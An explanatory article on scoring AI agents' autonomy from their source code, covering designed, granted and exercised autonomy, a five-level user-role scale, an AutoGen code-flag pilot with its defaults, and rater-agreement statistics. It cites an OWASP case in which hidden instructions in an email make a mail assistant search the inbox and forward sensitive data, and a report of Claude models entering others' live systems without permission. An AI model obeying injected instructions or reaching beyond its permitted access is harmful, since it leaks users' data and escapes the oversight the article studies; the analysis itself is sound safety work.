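# Measuring an AI agent's autonomy from its code and documentation

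## What autonomy means for an agent system, and what can be read without running it

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions, such as opening files, searching the web, running programs or sending messages, and other code carries them out. An agent's autonomy usually means how much it does before a person can approve or reject its actions. Some agents draft a reply and wait for approval, while others work through a whole inbox overnight. Developers and regulators want to measure autonomy because it affects how much damage a mistake can do and who is responsible for it.

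The direct way to measure an agent's autonomy is to run it and observe what it does, which gives a run-time measure. A static measure is instead based on reading the agent's source code, its public documentation, and its makers' published descriptions of its tools and skills, without running it. How much a static measure can capture depends on what the agent consists of, because different people define its parts in different places.

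### The parts of an agent system

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), an essay by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, divides an agent into four components. The model supplies the reasoning. The harness holds the instructions and guardrails that the model operates under. Tools are the services the model can use, such as a calendar or expense software. The environment is the product and machine on which the agent runs, including the files and networks they can reach. Elsewhere Anthropic defines the harness more concretely, as the system that processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls and returns results. Other writers call it scaffolding or orchestration code. The term "agent system" covers the model together with the code, tools and settings that let it take actions.

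Suppose a software company sells an email assistant to a law firm and an online shop, and both run identical code. When a message arrives, the code sends the model the message text, instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns text that names a tool and the values to pass to it, such as the send function with an address and a body. The code parses this text, checks whether a person has to approve the step, calls the tool with a stored credential, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again. Only the law firm requires a lawyer's approval before any email goes out.

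| Part | In the email assistant | Where someone specifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Reads the mail and proposes the next step | Source code or deployment settings name it; the provider trains it |
| Orchestration code | Runs the loop and ends it | Source code |
| Tools | Search the mailbox, draft, send | Source code, or a list of outside tool servers in the settings |
| Credentials | The token that opens the mailbox | Deployment settings and the mail provider's records |
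| Sandbox | The boundary between the assistant and the rest of the server | Host machine, sometimes at the request of the source code |
| Human approval | The button a lawyer presses before an email goes out | Source code, deployment settings, user settings or the mail system |

An agent's code may not show which tools it can use, because many agents now get tools from outside, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard released by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explains that a developer exposes a data source through an MCP server, and any application that works as an MCP client can connect to it. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, a host application creates the clients, controls which connections they may make, and handles consent and user authorization. In July 2026, the protocol's maintainers counted close to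 half a billion downloads a month of their main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a public database of 30 widely used agents, reports that 20 of them support MCP. If the email assistant uses MCP this way, its source code may contain only an instruction to connect to whatever servers the customer has listed. Someone reading the code can tell that the assistant can use outside tools, but has to check each customer's settings to find out which ones.

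An agent's source code may not show what its credentials allow it to do. OWASP, an organisation that publishes lists of common software security risks, gives an example in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*. A personal assistant has access to a mailbox so that it can summarise incoming mail, but the plugin its developer chose can also send mail. An attacker emails the user a message with hidden instructions, and the assistant searches the inbox for sensitive information and forwards it. OWASP suggests that the developer could choose a plugin that only reads mail. Alternatively, the assistant could get a read-only session through OAuth, a protocol that lets users give an application limited access to their accounts, or the user could review each draft and press "send" themselves. The choice of plugin is visible in the source code, but the mail provider holds the session's permissions, so an assistant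 whose code contains a send function may be unable to send anything. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that excessive agency ranks third in the 2026 edition of the list.

Code only partly determines an agent's sandbox, the boundary enforced from outside the agent that limits the files, networks and processes it can reach. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study of scoring agents by code inspection, gives the example of AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. By default, AutoGen runs model-written code in a Docker container, an isolated software environment, so that the code cannot directly alter the host machine. The container can still reach the internet unless someone configures it otherwise.

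Approval rules are more scattered than any other part of the system. In Anthropic's own products, the user can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". OWASP notes that a developer may also put the approval step in a downstream system, outside the application. For example, the law firm's mail server could hold every outgoing message for review without the rule appearing anywhere in the assistant's code.

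### Decision autonomy, and three things it can describe

Philosophers and roboticists have used "autonomy" to mean different things, from self-realisation to operating without a cable. Cihon and colleagues use "decision autonomy", the ability of an AI system to carry out decisions without human oversight. They take the term from Walsh and co-authors, and chose it partly because regulators have moved toward a similar meaning. The EU AI Act, for example, describes AI systems as having some independence from human involvement and some capability to operate without human intervention.

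The definition alone doesn't specify what the decisions are about. War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* argues that calling a machine autonomous is meaningless unless one names the task or function it performs, and that a mine and a toaster carry very different risks. The email assistant may sort mail without supervision but still need a lawyer's approval to send any message. Cihon and colleagues address this problem by splitting autonomy into impact (what actions the system can take, and in what environment) and oversight (how people direct and monitor it).

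The word "ability" is also ambiguous. It could refer to what the product can do as written, what it can do in one customer's installation, or what it does on a particular occasion. The terms designed, granted and exercised autonomy refer to these three meanings, respectively.

Designed autonomy is what the code allows. The email assistant's code can send a message without human review, so its designed autonomy includes unsupervised sending for both the law firm and the shop. Granted autonomy is what a particular deployment permits. The shop has enabled unsupervised sending, while the law firm has disabled it. HubSpot's Breeze agents are a real example of a product that lets customers make this choice. Staufer and colleagues record that the customer decides while building the agent whether its actions need approval. They do by default, but agents that start automatically when some data changes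 can run in the background without approval.

Exercised autonomy is what the agent does in use, and it can be higher or lower than the other two. A lawyer who approves two hundred drafts without reading them has in effect left the decisions to the assistant, regardless of its settings. The shop's assistant may never send anything, because the staff only ask it for summaries. According to *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024), designers of autonomous systems can specify a level during development, but run-time behaviour may fall below or exceed it, and an outside observer has had no way to measure which.

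Anthropic reports that users sometimes stop paying attention to approval prompts when a task needs dozens of actions. It also reports that Claude checks in with the user about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt only slightly more often. These are a company's findings about its own product, but they suggest that some pauses come from the model's training, so someone reading the orchestration code and settings would not find their cause there.

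The three kinds of autonomy are also not strictly nested, because a customer can grant an assistant more than its design provides for. With MCP, for example, the shop can connect a payments server that the assistant's developers never considered, and its assistant can then do things that aren't listed in the code.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement". Recent work on agents tends to borrow its scale, which names each level after the role left to the user, who may be a person or another agent. The paper separates autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which depends heavily on the tools available. An agent that can only call a calculator but does so all day in the background has low agency and high autonomy,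 while an agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has high agency and low autonomy.

Their argument rests on a worked example. They hold the model, the tools, the computer and the request fixed (the user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release) and change only the user's part in the work:

- **Level 1, operator.** The user plans and drives. The agent suggests search queries when the user opens a browser, summarises a report on request and completes lines of code, but carries out nothing without the user's say.
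- **Level 2, collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan, which the user edits directly. They divide the tasks and work in parallel, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time.
- **Level 3, consultant.** The agent leads and asks the user for expertise and preferences. The user can comment, pause the work and request changes, but may have no means of taking control.
- **Level 4, approver.** The agent turns to the user only when something blocks it, such as a missing password, a failure it cannot resolve or a consequential action that needs a signature.
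- **Level 5, observer.** The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

The distinction between consultant and approver is the subtlest. When writing the report, a Level 3 agent may ask what the user wants from it, whereas a Level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to approve or reject it.

On this scale, the law firm's lawyer is an approver. The shop's staff are observers, or close to it if they can still send the assistant a correction, so the same code has produced two levels. The law firm's level can also differ from what its settings suggest. A lawyer who tells the assistant which messages to answer and rewrites every draft is acting more like a collaborator, even though nobody has changed a setting. Because the levels describe a relation between a user and an agent, the code may determine only a range of levels. Feng and colleagues accept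 code inspection as a preliminary evaluation that takes few resources, but add that it does "not capture the nature of user-agent interactions".

They propose autonomy certificates, in which an outside body would state the maximum level at which an agent can operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, so the level applies to a configuration rather than to a product. To find the level, they propose an "assisted evaluation", which runs the agent on a task with no help, then adds user involvement step by step until the agent reaches a set success rate. This method is hard to reconcile with their claim that autonomy is separate from capability. An assistant that never consults anyone and often fails would need a lot of help to pass, so it would be rated less autonomous than its code makes it.

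Others have nonetheless adopted Feng and colleagues' scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses it to sort companies' in-house agents by risk, and the AI Agent Index uses it to describe products. It can be confused with an earlier scale by Morris and co-authors, whose levels name the role of the AI rather than the user. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares the two. "AI as a consultant" is Level 2 on the Morris scale, where the AI acts only when a human invokes it, while "user as a consultant" is Level 3 on the Feng scale, where the agent takes the initiative. Morris and co-authors also tie higher autonomy to advancing capability, whereas Feng and colleagues want to separate the two.

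### Precedents in vehicles and robots

Scales of this sort go back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea equipment. The best known today are the driving-automation levels of SAE, the automotive engineering body. They depend on how bounded the driving environment is, who performs the driving tasks, and who takes over when something fails. For robots and drones, the US standards institute NIST began by defining vocabulary in its *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2004). The resulting levels depend on context, including the complexity of the mission and the difficulty of the environment. This makes them laborious to apply, and RoboticLab's *Autonomy levels* lists as one drawback that the method gives no way to test all possible missions and tasks.

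Durst, Gray and Trentini (2011), in *A Non-Contextual Model for Evaluating the Autonomy Level*, tried to measure autonomy without reference to the mission. They worked from the architecture of an unmanned ground vehicle and produced a single number, the "non-contextual autonomous potential", which runs from fully non-autonomous to fully autonomous. Their 2013 paper, *Development of a non-contextual model for determining the autonomy level*, extended the approach to unmanned systems in general. This potential, predicted from how a machine is built, is close to designed autonomy. The model also drew on tests of the vehicle's components, so the measure was not purely static.

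### The case for reading instead of running

Cihon and colleagues give several reasons for using static measures on agents built on language models, and one is to avoid harm. To find out whether the email assistant will send mail unsupervised, a tester has to give it a mailbox, and if the mailbox is live, its mistakes have real effects. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other parties' live systems without permission, which illustrates what an agent can do when it has working tools and is poorly contained. Reading the code avoids this risk, and doing so before a run-time test can help decide how much security the test needs.

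Reading the code also takes less work than running the agent. A safe test needs a copy of the shop's mailbox, with a mail server and invented correspondents, and must be repeated because the model's output varies. In the code, a single parameter may determine whether the loop ever waits for a person. The code can also be read before the agent has any customers, so a developer can find a path that sends messages unsupervised, and change the default, before there is any granted or exercised autonomy to measure.

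The last reason for inspection is coverage, since an evaluator can ask the same questions about many agents, or about every new version of one, and compare the answers. So far there is little evidence that this works at scale. In the pilot, three researchers scored ten applications, and Cihon and colleagues leave larger-scale scoring with AI-assisted grading to future work. They also list things that inspection misses, including behaviour that emerges only in use and dependence on outside services. Coverage also depends on access. Staufer and colleagues found that 23 of the 30 agents in their index were fully closed at the product level. Without the developer's cooperation, an outsider can read only the documents and published descriptions of those agents.

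## Scoring autonomy from orchestration code

Most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents*, so they mainly show how well an agent performs tasks. In their pilot, Cihon and colleagues instead scored how much independence developers had written into their AutoGen applications. They first presented the method at a 2024 workshop of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

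AutoGen suits this method because it exposes the relevant choices as named settings, which a rater can look for in every AutoGen application. A developer creates several agents in Python, configures each one and starts a conversation between them. One agent might write a program while another runs it and reports the result, and a single parameter determines whether the second agent asks a person first. More than 2,300 GitHub repositories depended on AutoGen when the paper came out, so there were many applications to choose from.

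### Five attributes and their code flags

The method scores five attributes, two for impact (actions and environment) and three for oversight (orchestration, human-in-the-loop and observability). Each attribute has three levels of autonomy, and each level has a code flag, which is a parameter value or pattern that a rater can find in the code. Each cell below gives the level's meaning, then its flag.

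| Attribute and parameter | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions: `code_execution_config` | Conversation only; set to `False` | Preset tools; set to `False`, with "execute the function" in the system message | Arbitrary code; no `False` present |
| Environment: `use_docker` and `browser_config` | Limited internet, memory and computing power; Docker on, no browser set | Docker container; Docker on, browser set | Internet and host machine; Docker off |
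| Orchestration: `max_rounds` or `max_consecutive_auto_reply` | Predetermined flow; limit of 1 or less, or never called | Flexible but finite; limit above 1 | Unbounded; no limit set |
| Human-in-the-loop: `human_input_mode` | Always consults the user; `ALWAYS` | Consults the user about stopping; `TERMINATE` or a mixture | Never consults the user; `NEVER` |
| Observability: search for logging, display and reply functions | Dashboard or explanations for users; display configured | Logs; caching, logging or tracing in use | No logs; nothing similar found |

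Running code ranks above using preset tools because a program can do anything software can do, including controlling physical machinery. A preset tool, such as a search on one search engine, can only do what its developer wrote. The two orchestration parameters limit how long agents can keep going by capping how many times in a row an agent can reply automatically and how many rounds a group chat among several agents can last.

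Cihon and colleagues left out some other factors that affect autonomy, including how specific the agent's goals are, how it interacts with other agents and what it falls back on when something fails. These depend on the model or the deployment, so a rater can't read them from AutoGen's settings.

The flags also don't always match the levels they stand for. The lowest level of orchestration is a predetermined flow, but the flag only checks the length of the conversation. Microsoft's *agentchat.groupchat*, a reference page for AutoGen 0.2, lists several ways to choose which agent speaks next. By default the language model chooses, but a developer can select "round_robin", which makes the agents speak in a fixed order. A round-robin chat with twenty rounds would score in the middle, even though the developer has fixed who speaks when. (The page also spells the parameter `max_round`, so a search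 for the paper's `max_rounds` would miss it.)

### Scoring a small configuration

Suppose the company behind the email assistant builds a version in AutoGen 0.2. One agent writes short Python scripts that sort and answer mail, and another agent runs them.

```python
writer = AssistantAgent("writer", llm_config=llm_config)

runner = UserProxyAgent(
    "runner",
    human_input_mode="ALWAYS",
    max_consecutive_auto_reply=5,
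    code_execution_config={"work_dir": "mail", "use_docker": True},
)

runner.initiate_chat(writer, message="Sort this morning's mail.")
```

The first line creates the agent that writes scripts, and it contains none of the flags. The last line starts the conversation. The settings of `runner` determine most of the scores:

| What the rater finds | Attribute | Level |
|---|---|---|
| `human_input_mode="ALWAYS"` | Human-in-the-loop | Lower |
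| `max_consecutive_auto_reply=5` | Orchestration | Middle |
| `code_execution_config` has a value other than `False` | Actions | Higher |
| `"use_docker": True`, and no `browser_config` | Environment | Lower |
| No logging, caching or display | Observability | Higher |

The assistant can run any programs it writes, but it runs them in a container and consults a person at every message. It gets the lower score for environment even though the container can reach the internet by default.

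If the developer changes `"ALWAYS"` to `"NEVER"`, the human-in-the-loop score moves from lower to higher and the other four scores stay the same. Before the change, `runner` asks a person about each script before running it. This follows from the order of steps in *TimeReplyAgent*, a documentation page from AG2, which is a fork of AutoGen that kept the older design: an agent checks for human input, then executes tools or code, then asks the model for a reply. After the change, `runner` executes each script as soon as it arrives, including one that sends an email. The limit of five replies also starts to matter, because AutoGen ignores it in `ALWAYS` mode.

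### What happens when a flag is missing

Developers often leave settings out, and AutoGen then uses a default. For two of the code flags, an omission counts as evidence of high autonomy: not setting code execution to `False`, and not limiting replies or rounds. The documentation for AutoGen 0.2 shows that both flags can be misleading.

| Missing setting | Score under the code flags | What AutoGen 0.2 does |
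|---|---|---|
| `code_execution_config` | Higher on actions | A `UserProxyAgent` runs code; an `AssistantAgent` or plain `ConversableAgent` does not |
| `use_docker` | No separate rule | Uses Docker from version 0.2.8 onwards |
| `max_round` | Higher on orchestration | Ends the group chat after 10 rounds |
| `max_consecutive_auto_reply` | Higher on orchestration | Applies a limit of 100 replies |
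| `human_input_mode` | No separate rule | A `UserProxyAgent` asks at every message, a `ConversableAgent` asks about stopping, an `AssistantAgent` never asks |

Whether an agent runs code by default depends on its class. AG2's *UserProxyAgent* describes an agent that stands in for the user and has code execution enabled by default. Microsoft's *agentchat.assistant_agent* says that an `AssistantAgent` doesn't execute code by default and leaves that to the user. Both are versions of `ConversableAgent`, for which AG2's *agentchat.conversable_agent* sets the code execution default to `False`. An application made up entirely of agents like `writer` would therefore score higher on actions, even if its agents could only talk.

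The default has also changed over time. In an early copy of Microsoft's AutoGen source, a `ConversableAgent` with no code-execution setting could run code. The same application code can therefore produce an agent that can run code or one that can't, depending on the installed AutoGen version, so a rater has to note the version as well as the flags.

The rule for missing limits can put two applications in the wrong order. If the developer deletes `max_consecutive_auto_reply=5` from the example, the orchestration score rises from middle to higher, which is supposed to mean unbounded, but AutoGen would apply a limit of 100. Another developer who writes `max_consecutive_auto_reply=1000` gets the middle score while allowing ten times as many replies. For group chats, AG2 defaults to ten rounds. A developer can also limit a two-agent chat with `max_turns`, which isn't among the flags, so an application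 that stops after two turns could score as unbounded.

Human input is harder to score because the three classes have three different defaults. In the example, `runner` always asks and `writer` never does. A rater who counts only what the developer wrote would score the application as lower, while one who includes the defaults would find a mixture and score it in the middle. The lower score seems right because `writer` only proposes scripts and `runner` asks before executing them.

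In January 2024, AutoGen began running code in a Docker container by default. Before then, it ran code on whatever machine it was installed on unless the developer specified otherwise, according to AG2's *Code execution is now by default inside docker container* (2024). Now, if Docker isn't running, AutoGen raises an error and the user has to start Docker or opt out. The user can opt out by setting `use_docker` to `False` for each agent, or by setting an environment variable, `AUTOGEN_USE_DOCKER`, which applies to every agent. An operator can set this variable on the server without changing the application's code. The shop could use it to let the email assistant run code on the shop's own machine while the law firm kept the container, and a rater reading the code would give both the same score. The variable therefore changes granted autonomy but not designed autonomy.

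Defaults also affect the observability score. Caching counts as evidence for the middle level, and Microsoft's *Migration Guide* notes that AutoGen 0.2 caches by default. A rater who counted this default would move the example from the higher level to the middle one, although storing a model's replies doesn't help the user follow what the assistant is doing.

### Results for ten applications

Cihon and colleagues chose the ten applications by taking the five most-starred open-source GitHub repositories that depend on AutoGen and adding five they considered "uniquely significant", such as AutoGen Studio. This favours popular projects and ones they judged important, so the results don't describe AutoGen applications in general. The three raters agreed substantially overall, but less on actions, environment and observability, and then settled on consensus scores.

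The table gives the consensus results, with lower, middle and higher written as 1, 2 and 3. The last column adds the first four scores to show the effect of totaling them, which the original paper does not do.

| Application | Actions | Environment | Orchestration | Human-in-the-loop | Observability | Total without observability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letta | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Langflow | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
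| AutoGen Studio | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| Sibyl System | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| Composio | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| h2oGPT | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Dream Team | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| GPT-Academic | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| AutoTx | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| GraphRag_Ollama | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Eight of the ten applications can run arbitrary code, seven operate in an unconstrained environment and seven never consult the user. GraphRag_Ollama, which reasons over a body of data, is the most constrained. Cihon and colleagues suggest that developers may restrict specialised applications to make them reliable at one job.

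Some of these products are platforms, which makes their scores harder to interpret. People use AutoGen Studio and Composio to build applications, and they choose whether code runs inside or outside Docker. A high score for AutoGen Studio reflects what someone could build with it, but an application built there may be much more restricted. Cihon and colleagues propose separating platforms from applications in future work.

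The paper's text states that no system received lower scores on observability, but its results table puts five systems at the lower level and none at the higher. The table is probably right, because the paper attributes the finding to open-source developers tending to care about transparency and keep logs, which would account for the absence of systems with no logs at all. The intended claim may have been that no system had low observability, which corresponds to higher autonomy on the paper's scale.

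### How much the defaults explain

A main conclusion of the paper is that a framework's defaults shape the applications built on it. According to Cihon and colleagues, developers "readily used" AutoGen's default arrangements for human oversight and followed most of its other defaults too. They single out Composio as an exception because it consistently overrode the Docker default and ran code outside the container. If they are right, a framework's makers can change many applications at once by changing its defaults. AutoGen's makers tried to do this in version 0.2.8 by moving to Docker, a change that applied to any developer who upgraded and hadn't chosen a setting.

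However, the scores support this conclusion less clearly than the text does. The flag for the higher level of environment is `use_docker=False`. If the raters applied it strictly, all seven applications at that level had turned Docker off, and Composio was typical. The human-in-the-loop scores raise a similar doubt. Seven applications never consult the user, whereas a `UserProxyAgent` left at its default consults the user at every message. The consensus scores alone don't show whether these applications relied on the `AssistantAgent` default, which is to never ask, or whether their developers changed the setting.

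Developers also copy examples. The quick-start code in an older README for AutoGen turns Docker off, with a comment recommending that users turn it on. A developer who pasted this code into a new project would override the safer default without deciding to. A static measure correctly records that the code runs outside Docker, but it can't show whether the developer chose that setting deliberately or just copied it.

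The conclusion about defaults also comes from a team with a tie to AutoGen, since co-author Gagan Bansal worked at Microsoft and co-wrote the paper that introduced the framework. His knowledge of its settings would have helped the team choose their flags, but someone with no such tie would be better placed to judge whether the defaults worked. A direct test would compare applications before and after a default changed, which the pilot didn't do.

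### One agent asks, the others do not

An AutoGen application can consult a person and still do most of its work without one. AutoGen lets a developer attach a "nested chat" to an agent, so that a message to that agent starts a separate conversation among other agents. By default, according to AG2's documentation, the receiving agent first checks whether to stop or ask for human input, then starts the nested chat and returns a summary of it as its reply.

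In the email assistant, the outer agent could ask a lawyer, "Shall I deal with the Jones correspondence?" If she agrees, one sub-agent searches the mailbox, another drafts a reply and a third sends it. All three have `human_input_mode="NEVER"`. The lawyer has approved the task but not the email, and she sees only a summary after the email is sent.

Cihon and colleagues warn that looking for a human in the loop can mislead raters in such cases, because complex, opaque interactions can happen behind the agent that asks the human. Their flag for mixed settings gives the nested assistant a middle score, but it could also give one to the earlier `runner` and `writer` pair, where a person sees every script before it runs. To tell the two apart, a rater has to trace which agent takes the consequential action and whether anyone is asked immediately before it.

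The problem shows up in the pilot's results. The text describes Dream Team (a software-development application) and GraphRag_Ollama in the same way: each has one sub-agent that involves a person, while the sub-agents that do the work run without one. The mixed-settings rule should put both at the middle level. But the consensus scores place Dream Team at the higher level, where agents never consult the user, and GraphRag_Ollama at the lower level, where they always do. The text mentions that the person may serve as a fallback or as the main source of input, which could explain why the raters scored the two differently, but the flags contain no rule for this distinction.

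Even an accurate count of approvals may not show how autonomous an agent is. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs approval for every mouse click. They suggest that the answer may depend on the kind of action that follows the approval. A lawyer who approves only an agent's outgoing mail may have more control over what matters than one who approves its every search.

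### Why the scores should not be added up

Cihon and colleagues report five separate scores. Adding them into one total, as a regulator or buyer comparing many products might do, would hide differences between the products. In the table, Composio, h2oGPT, Dream Team and GPT-Academic all total 10, with four different combinations of scores.

Composio and GPT-Academic differ the most, although both have a total score of 10. Both can run arbitrary code in an unconstrained environment. Composio follows a predetermined flow and never consults the user, while GPT-Academic has no set limit on its interactions but always consults the user. If Composio generates a harmful command, nobody sees it before it runs. GPT-Academic's user can reject the same command, but may have to stay attentive for as long as the conversation lasts. A safety team would want to add an approval step to Composio and an interaction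 limit to GPT-Academic, but couldn't identify either need from the total score alone.

Adding the scores also assumes that every step between levels is the same size. Moving from conversation to preset tools would have to add as much autonomy as moving from preset tools to arbitrary code, or from keeping a container to removing it. Nothing in the method supports this, because the levels only give an order. The ranking can also depend on this assumption. AutoGen Studio totals 11 and GPT-Academic 10, but if orchestration counts three times, AutoGen Studio gets 15 and GPT-Academic 16. Including observability at its ordinary weight breaks the four-way tie, with GPT-Academic at 12 and the other three at 11.

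The attributes also depend on one another. Moving an agent that can only hold a conversation from a container to the host machine raises its total score, even though it has no code to run there. The same move lets an agent that runs arbitrary code access the machine's files. Cihon and colleagues describe impact as an interplay between actions and environment, and say that future versions of the scale should reflect these dependencies.

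Some applications can be compared without a total score. Letta scores at least as high as Composio on all four attributes and higher on orchestration, so on this evidence Letta is more autonomous, however the attributes are weighted. GraphRag_Ollama scores no higher than any other application on any attribute. But Composio and GPT-Academic can't be ranked this way, because each scores higher than the other on one attribute. The same is true of any two applications with equal totals and different profiles. Ranking such pairs requires deciding which attribute matters more for a particular use.

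### What became of AutoGen and its flags

The code flags belong to AutoGen 0.2, which Microsoft has since replaced twice. In January 2025, Microsoft introduced version 0.4 with a new architecture (Microsoft, 2025). That version kept the names `AssistantAgent` and `UserProxyAgent` but moved many of the choices the flags had captured.

In the newer version, Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_agentchat.agents._user_proxy_agent* lists only three arguments for a `UserProxyAgent`: a name, a description and a function that receives a prompt and returns the user's input. `human_input_mode` is not among them. A rater would have to check whether the application includes such an agent, when it gets a turn, and whether its input function gets input from a person or returns a fixed answer. Code execution has moved to a separate `CodeExecutorAgent`, which runs code in Docker in Microsoft's example. A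 developer can limit a conversation with a stopping rule, such as the maximum number of messages in Microsoft's *autogen_agentchat.teams*.

The redesign makes orchestration easier to score in one respect, because the class name now gives some indication of whether the agents' order is fixed. Developers can choose `RoundRobinGroupChat`, in which agents take turns, or `SelectorGroupChat`. In version 0.2, a rater had to look up a separate parameter, which the code flags didn't include.

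In October 2025, Microsoft released a preview of Agent Framework, the successor to both AutoGen and Semantic Kernel, another of its development kits. It put the two older products into maintenance mode, with bug fixes and security patches but no new features, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern*. A later notice in AutoGen's README describes the project as community managed and directs new users to Agent Framework. By April 2026, Microsoft (2026) was offering tools that analyse AutoGen code and plan its move to the new framework.

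The move to Agent Framework changes the defaults again. An `AssistantAgent` in AutoGen 0.4 stops after one round of tool calls unless the developer raises the limit, while an agent in Agent Framework keeps calling tools until it has finished. A developer who migrates an application without adjusting for this difference could accidentally make it more autonomous.

The original flags still exist in AG2. According to AG2, the current `UserProxyAgent` sets `human_input_mode` to `ALWAYS` and turns code execution on by default, while `ConversableAgent` keeps `TERMINATE` and `False` for the same settings. A rater can therefore use the original method on AG2 applications and on older projects still on AutoGen 0.2. The five attributes still make sense for other frameworks, but someone has to work out a new set of flags for each one and update them when the framework changes.

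### Other frameworks and larger samples

No published study appears to have extended the method to other frameworks or to a larger set of AutoGen applications. The closest later work analyzes the code of many agents, but for other purposes.

*Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) classifies projects from their source code, using categories that could apply to any framework instead of one framework's parameters. The categories for isolation are none, separate processes, a container, or a WebAssembly sandbox, which confines a program within a restricted runtime. There are eight categories for how sub-agents are arranged, from no sub-agents to swarms. When a project falls between categories, the paper adds a confidence note instead of forcing a choice, which would have been useful for Dream Team and GraphRag_Ollama. But most of the categories don't rank projects by autonomy.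 For example, a workflow written as a configuration file can consult people as often, or as rarely, as one written in ordinary code.

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) analyses a much larger sample, 157 open-source agent projects. They were found by searching GitHub for terms such as "coding agent" and "browser agent", then adding projects from curated lists and related repositories. The study examines how developers check the quality of agents and does not score autonomy, but the same collection could be used for a larger trial of code inspection. Like the pilot, that trial would have no conversation-only systems to test the lowest level of the actions scale, because the study only included projects where the model can trigger an action, such as editing a file or running a command.

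## Whether human raters and AI graders agree on the scores

Two people can apply the same code flags to the same application and reach different scores, because they may interpret missing settings and nested agents differently. Cihon and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa to measure how much the three raters in the AutoGen pilot agreed before they settled on consensus scores. This statistic measures agreement among any fixed number of raters who sort items into categories.

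### How Fleiss' kappa works

Raters sometimes agree by luck. If most applications can run arbitrary code, two raters who guess "higher" most of the time will often agree without having read anything. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this by comparing the agreement the raters reached with the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the observed agreement, which is the share of rater pairs that gave an item the same score, averaged over all items. Three raters make three pairs, so an item counts as 1 if all three raters agree, 1/3 if only two agree and 0 if all three differ.

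Pₑ is the agreement expected if the raters scored at random but used each level as often as they actually did. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of all scores at the three levels, then Pₑ = p₁² + p₂² + p₃². Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

On orchestration, for example, the three raters all agreed on seven applications and split two to one on the other three, so P is (7 + 3 × 1/3) / 10, or 0.80. Of their 30 scores, 5 were lower, 16 middle and 9 higher, which makes Pₑ about 0.40. Kappa is therefore 0.40 / 0.60, or about 0.67.

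### The pilot's results

The kappa values below are the ones Cihon and colleagues report. The other columns follow from the three raters' individual scores.

| Attribute | Unanimous scores | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | 7 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Human-in-the-loop | 8 of 10 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Environment | 7 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
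| Observability | 5 of 10 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Actions | 7 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| Overall | 34 of 50 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

Cihon and colleagues call the overall figure "substantial", and note that environment, observability and actions score too low for that label. The label comes from a 1977 scale on which substantial agreement starts just above 0.6. Landis and Koch, who proposed the scale, based the cut-offs on their own opinion, so the difference between 0.60 for environment and 0.65 for human-in-the-loop means little.

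Fleiss' kappa also ignores the order of the levels. It treats a split between lower and higher the same as a split between lower and middle, although only 2 of the pilot's 16 splits were between lower and higher. The researchers also calculated a form of Krippendorff's alpha that treats neighbouring levels as closer together. Alpha is 0.74 overall. Agreement on observability rises to 0.77 on this measure, because the raters never differed by more than one level on that attribute. *One Skill Too Many* (2026), a study of conflicts between add-on skills for coding agents, uses alpha thresholds of 0.8 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones. By that standard, the pilot's scores support tentative conclusions.

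### Why the overall figure exceeds the average

The mean kappa across the five attributes is 0.54, but the overall kappa is 0.64. Pooling the attributes into one calculation can produce a gap like this. Suppose two raters score ten systems on two attributes. They agree on "high" for eight systems on the first attribute and on "low" for eight systems on the second, and on each attribute they disagree about the other two systems.

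| | Both "high" | Both "low" | Split | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute A | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.82 | −0.11 |
| Attribute B | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.82 | −0.11 |
| Pooled | 8 | 8 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

On attribute A, 18 of the 20 scores are "high", so chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82, and the raters do slightly worse than chance. After pooling, half of the 40 scores are "high" and chance agreement falls to 0.50. The raters are no better at telling one system from another, but they now beat chance because they know that attribute A usually gets "high" and attribute B usually gets "low".

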